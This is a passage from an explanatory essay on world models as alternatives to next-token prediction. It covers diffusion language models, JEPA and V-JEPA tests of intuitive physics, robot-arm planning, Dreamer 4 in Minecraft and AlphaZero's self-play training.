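Trainin and colleagues cite LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models from 2025, as evidence that diffusion can compete with strong next-token models at comparable compute. They also tested Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, and DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model that Google derived from Gemma 4, against three next-token models. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku, with DiffusionGemma the strongest overall. On a test of planning trips between cities, Dream was competitive with the next-token models, but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because the scoring software couldn't parse its answers.

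This is weak evidence about the training objective because, as Trainin and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differed in size, training data, post-training and generation method. Countdown and Sudoku also suit a model that can fill in the most certain parts first. Many real tasks have no obvious starting point, and a next-token model can often work one out in a written draft. A fairer test would compare models trained on the same text and given equal computation to answer, including the computation the next-token model uses for its draft.

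## Latent-prediction world models and learning by self-play

Multi-token prediction and diffusion change what a model predicts, but the model still learns from text. Yann LeCun, who made the argument about errors building up, proposed a larger change in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He described systems that would learn mostly from sensory data such as video, predict the results of their own actions and use those predictions to plan. He argued that they should not try to predict raw data in full detail.

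### Predicting an encoding of the missing part

Suppose a video shows a car passing a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf will be, although nobody could know. If a leaf is equally likely to be in either of two places and training minimises the squared error, the best guess is a blur covering both. Errors about the leaves can also outweigh errors about the car, because the car takes up fewer pixels.

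LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns two parts of an input into vectors and predicts one vector from the other. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the loss for V-JEPA, Meta's version for video:

L = ‖p(f(V)) − f′(V̄)‖₁

Here V is a video with some blocks hidden, V̄ is the hidden part, f is the encoder, f′ is a slowly changing copy of it, and p is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so predicting (2, 5) when the true encoding is (3, 3) gives a loss of 3. Training also shapes the encoder, so the encoder can learn to leave out the leaves and keep the car.

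JEPA is therefore still trained by prediction. Although the "A" in its name stands for "architecture", it mainly changes the training objective, since V-JEPA's encoder is a transformer. Dubois points out that V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 successor, cuts video into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

### Encodings that collapse

JEPA's encoder is free to leave out details of a video, so it could leave out everything. If it gave every video the vector (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) and the loss would be zero. NextLat, which predicts a text model's next vector, is partly protected from this because its vectors must also predict the next token, a second task that JEPA lacks.

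V-JEPA's designers use two measures to prevent collapse. They set the weights of f′ to a moving average of the encoder's weights:

θ′ₜ₊₁ = αθ′ₜ + (1 − α)θₜ

With α = 0.999, for example, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current encoder at each step. The training signal also doesn't pass through f′, so training can't reduce the loss by directly making the target easier to predict. A constant encoding would still have a loss of zero, but training rarely produces one in practice.

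*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) shows how much these measures matter for I-JEPA, the version for still images. With neither measure, a classifier using the encodings identified 1.3% of images correctly, barely above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 categories. Blocking the signal without the other measure raised accuracy to 21.3%, and using both raised it to 61.1%. Across these three setups, the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the encodings vary, rose from 8 to 35 to 187.

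### Testing for impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them pairs of scenes, one of which is physically impossible. A ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible scene. Researchers test video models in a similar way, but they measure prediction error, which they call "surprise", instead of looking time. A model gets a pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video.

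Garrido and colleagues ran V-JEPA on three such tests without training it on any of them. It got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab (guessing would get 50%). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape. In a more detailed analysis, a smaller version did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The comparison with language models is also uneven, because language models produce no prediction error for video and had to say in words which video was impossible. The researchers also reported the length of preceding video that gave the best score for each model and property.

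A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on each property the researchers considered, a result supporters often cite. Training processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model saw each clip about 2,000 times. This shows that V-JEPA can learn from a narrow sample of the world, but it needs many passes over that sample.

### A harder version of the test

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, introduced a more realistic test with detailed scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Most of V-JEPA's advantage disappeared:

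| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned encodings | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned encodings | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | An autoencoder's encodings | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

The gap between V-JEPA 2 and Gemini is within the margin of error, and each score is the best of several runs with different settings. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) measured only 52% for V-JEPA 2 on the same test. They also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, and it scored 50%.

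Cosmos came close to V-JEPA 2 on the first test, even though it predicts encodings from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. This complicates the explanation of the original result, because a model may not need to learn its encodings the JEPA way to do well on that test.

Next-token prediction can also reach V-JEPA 2's level on the harder test. *PhiZero* (2026) converts changes between video frames into a vocabulary of about 25,000 symbols and trains Qwen3-VL-4B, a multimodal language model, to predict the next symbol. The trained model chose the possible video 56.3% of the time.

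Other tests from 2026 suggest that stronger multimodal models still have trouble with physics, but the tests don't give comparable scores. *PhysVista* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 ranked third and fourth at describing what was visible but much lower at reasoning about how things would move. *PhyGround* (2026) describes a generated video in which a thrown frisbee falls unnaturally. People rated the video's gravity 1 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 5. Examples like this don't show how often such errors occur.

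### What the prediction error measures

A high prediction error may mean only that a video is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated difficulty from impossibility using simulated videos of a falling ball. The ball approached either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopped or kept falling. Stopping over the hole and falling through the platform are impossible, while the other two outcomes are normal.

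V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping than for continued falling in both settings, so its predictions seemed consistent with physics over the hole but backwards on the platform. A sudden stop may simply be harder to predict than a continued fall. A linear classifier trained on the model's encodings separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAEv2. The encodings therefore contained some relevant information that the model's prediction error didn't reliably reflect.

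A model's surprise can also come from parts of a video other than the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible. For a small V-JEPA model early in its training, prediction error over the whole video and prediction error at the event gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those 43, the model was right only because of errors elsewhere in the video.

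Changing the training data may help. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA that also takes actions as input, had higher errors when an object suddenly jumped to another place. But in one simple environment, its response to a jump was only 1.3 times its response to a colour change. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports a ratio of 7.5 for a model trained to compare the results of different actions taken from the same state.

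V-JEPA 2 has a clearer advantage when researchers train a classifier on the models' encodings instead of relying on prediction error. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders of the same size on Physion, where the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2%, VideoMAEv2 67.7% and people 74.2%. V-JEPA 2 did better than people when objects were linked together but worse on falling dominoes, which suggests that it wasn't simulating the events as people seem to. The encoders were trained on different data, so even this comparison doesn't show how much of V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoMAEv2 comes from its training objective.

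### From video to a robot arm

LeCun's main reason for building a world model is to plan with it. Assran and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of planning with V-JEPA 2. They trained its encoder on over a million hours of internet video, froze it, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The predictor, another transformer, learned how each movement of the arm changed the encoding.

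To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the desired result. It samples many sequences of movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and uses those closest to the goal's encoding to choose better sequences. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, observes the result, and repeats the process. The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The system picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object.

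This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from passive video and then need little robot data. Speed is a practical reason to predict encodings instead of video. Choosing one action took about 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes when planning with a version of Cosmos, which generates video. However, the tasks were short, and for picking and placing, people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

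LeCun has since left Meta and founded a start-up, AMI Labs. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the company aims to build general world models that predict the effects of actions, perhaps in business as well as in the physical world. Neither that article nor Daily Sabah's account of the field reports any test results from AMI Labs, so the evidence for LeCun's programme still comes mainly from Meta and academic groups.

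### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent can also practise inside a world model. In *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues credit the Dreamer series with showing that agents can learn complex behaviour entirely in imagined situations. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap applied this approach to Minecraft with Dreamer 4. To get a diamond there, a player has to gather materials and make a series of better tools, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

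Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its world model learned to predict how the screen would change after each action. Its policy, the part that chooses actions, began by imitating the players, then practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks. The policy never acted in the real game during training, yet it found a diamond in 0.7% of attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29%.

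The policy obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of attempts, but it did better after simulated practice than after imitation alone. Both policies had the same recordings and world model, so the improvement came from reward and simulated practice. Dreamer 4's world model is itself a transformer, but it isn't a JEPA, because its encodings come from a network trained to reconstruct the image. An earlier version, DreamerV3, found diamonds without human recordings, but it had to learn by playing the real game.

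### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with the rules of chess and no human games. It had a neural network that took a board position and gave a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. To choose a move, AlphaZero used the network to guide a search through possible continuations. It then trained the network on the games it played against itself, with this loss (leaving out a small penalty on the weights):

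L = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and πₐ is the share of the search spent on move a. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1, but the search finds that A loses a piece, so 50% of the search goes to B and only 30% to A. Training then raises the probability of B. The improved network guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

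The second term is the same kind of loss that trains a language model, except that the target comes from search instead of a person's choice. So AlphaZero, unlike Karvonen's chess model, gained nothing by copying people's mistakes. After 44 million games against itself, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero had learned ideas that people could use. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the continuations its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and if positions chosen with it could teach a weaker version of the network to play similar positions better.

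Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They saw AlphaZero's preferred moves, without any explanation in words, and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than practice. But this is a rare case of people learning from something researchers extracted from a network's activations.

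AlphaZero's strength might have come entirely from its search, so *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network running without search. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and is a transformer that treats each square as a token. The paper examined single forward passes of this network on puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

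In these puzzles, Leela makes a move, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. Patching in activations from an altered board at the square where Leela's second move would land made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. A probe also identified that second move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela rated one line clearly best.

This goes further than the evidence from rhyming couplets, because Leela's network represents a move that depends on the opponent's reply and uses it to choose what to play now. It shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead within one forward pass, but not that Leela compares several lines and picks the best, as the stronger kind of planning requires. AlphaZero's original network was not a transformer, but it was trained through search and self-play, as Leela was.

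Chess also suits this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, the program can play as many games as training requires, and the result of each game is clear. Mathematics and programming share some of these advantages, which is partly why developers concentrate on them when they use reinforcement learning on language models. There is no similarly clear test for whether a legal opinion is good or a reply to a friend is kind.

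### Grounding, data and matched comparisons

Zidan and colleagues argue that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, keep no lasting record of its state and struggle with long plans. The second claim is too strong if it concerns what text training can produce, since Othello-GPT learned to track a board from moves alone. The argument about grounding is stronger for skills such as grasping a cup, because text contains little information about how the fingers should move. Combining video with physical measurements over time may also help. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which does this, scored 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 points more than a similar model trained only on video.

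Supporters also point to how quickly people learn. Transformer's reporter needed about 50 hours of supervised driving to pass a test in Florida, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. But Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the comparison is between people and machine learning in general. Predicting encodings hasn't clearly made machines learn as quickly as people, since V-JEPA 2 needed a million hours of video before its 62 hours with robots. Dubois adds that there are roughly a billion recorded samples of actions and their results, compared with 10 trillion tokens of text.

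The clearest test of LeCun's claim about objectives would keep the data and network the same and change only the target. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) comes closer to this than most of the video studies. It trained JEPAs and next-token models on the same image captions, then tried to match their encodings to those of an image model without using any caption-image pairs. A good match lets the system label pictures it has never seen described. On a standard ten-category image set, the best JEPA labelled 86.0% of pictures correctly, while the next-token models averaged 25.5% and failed in half their runs. The objective therefore seems to affect how a text model arranges what it learns, at least at this small scale. The experiment didn't test whether either kind of model reasons or plans better.
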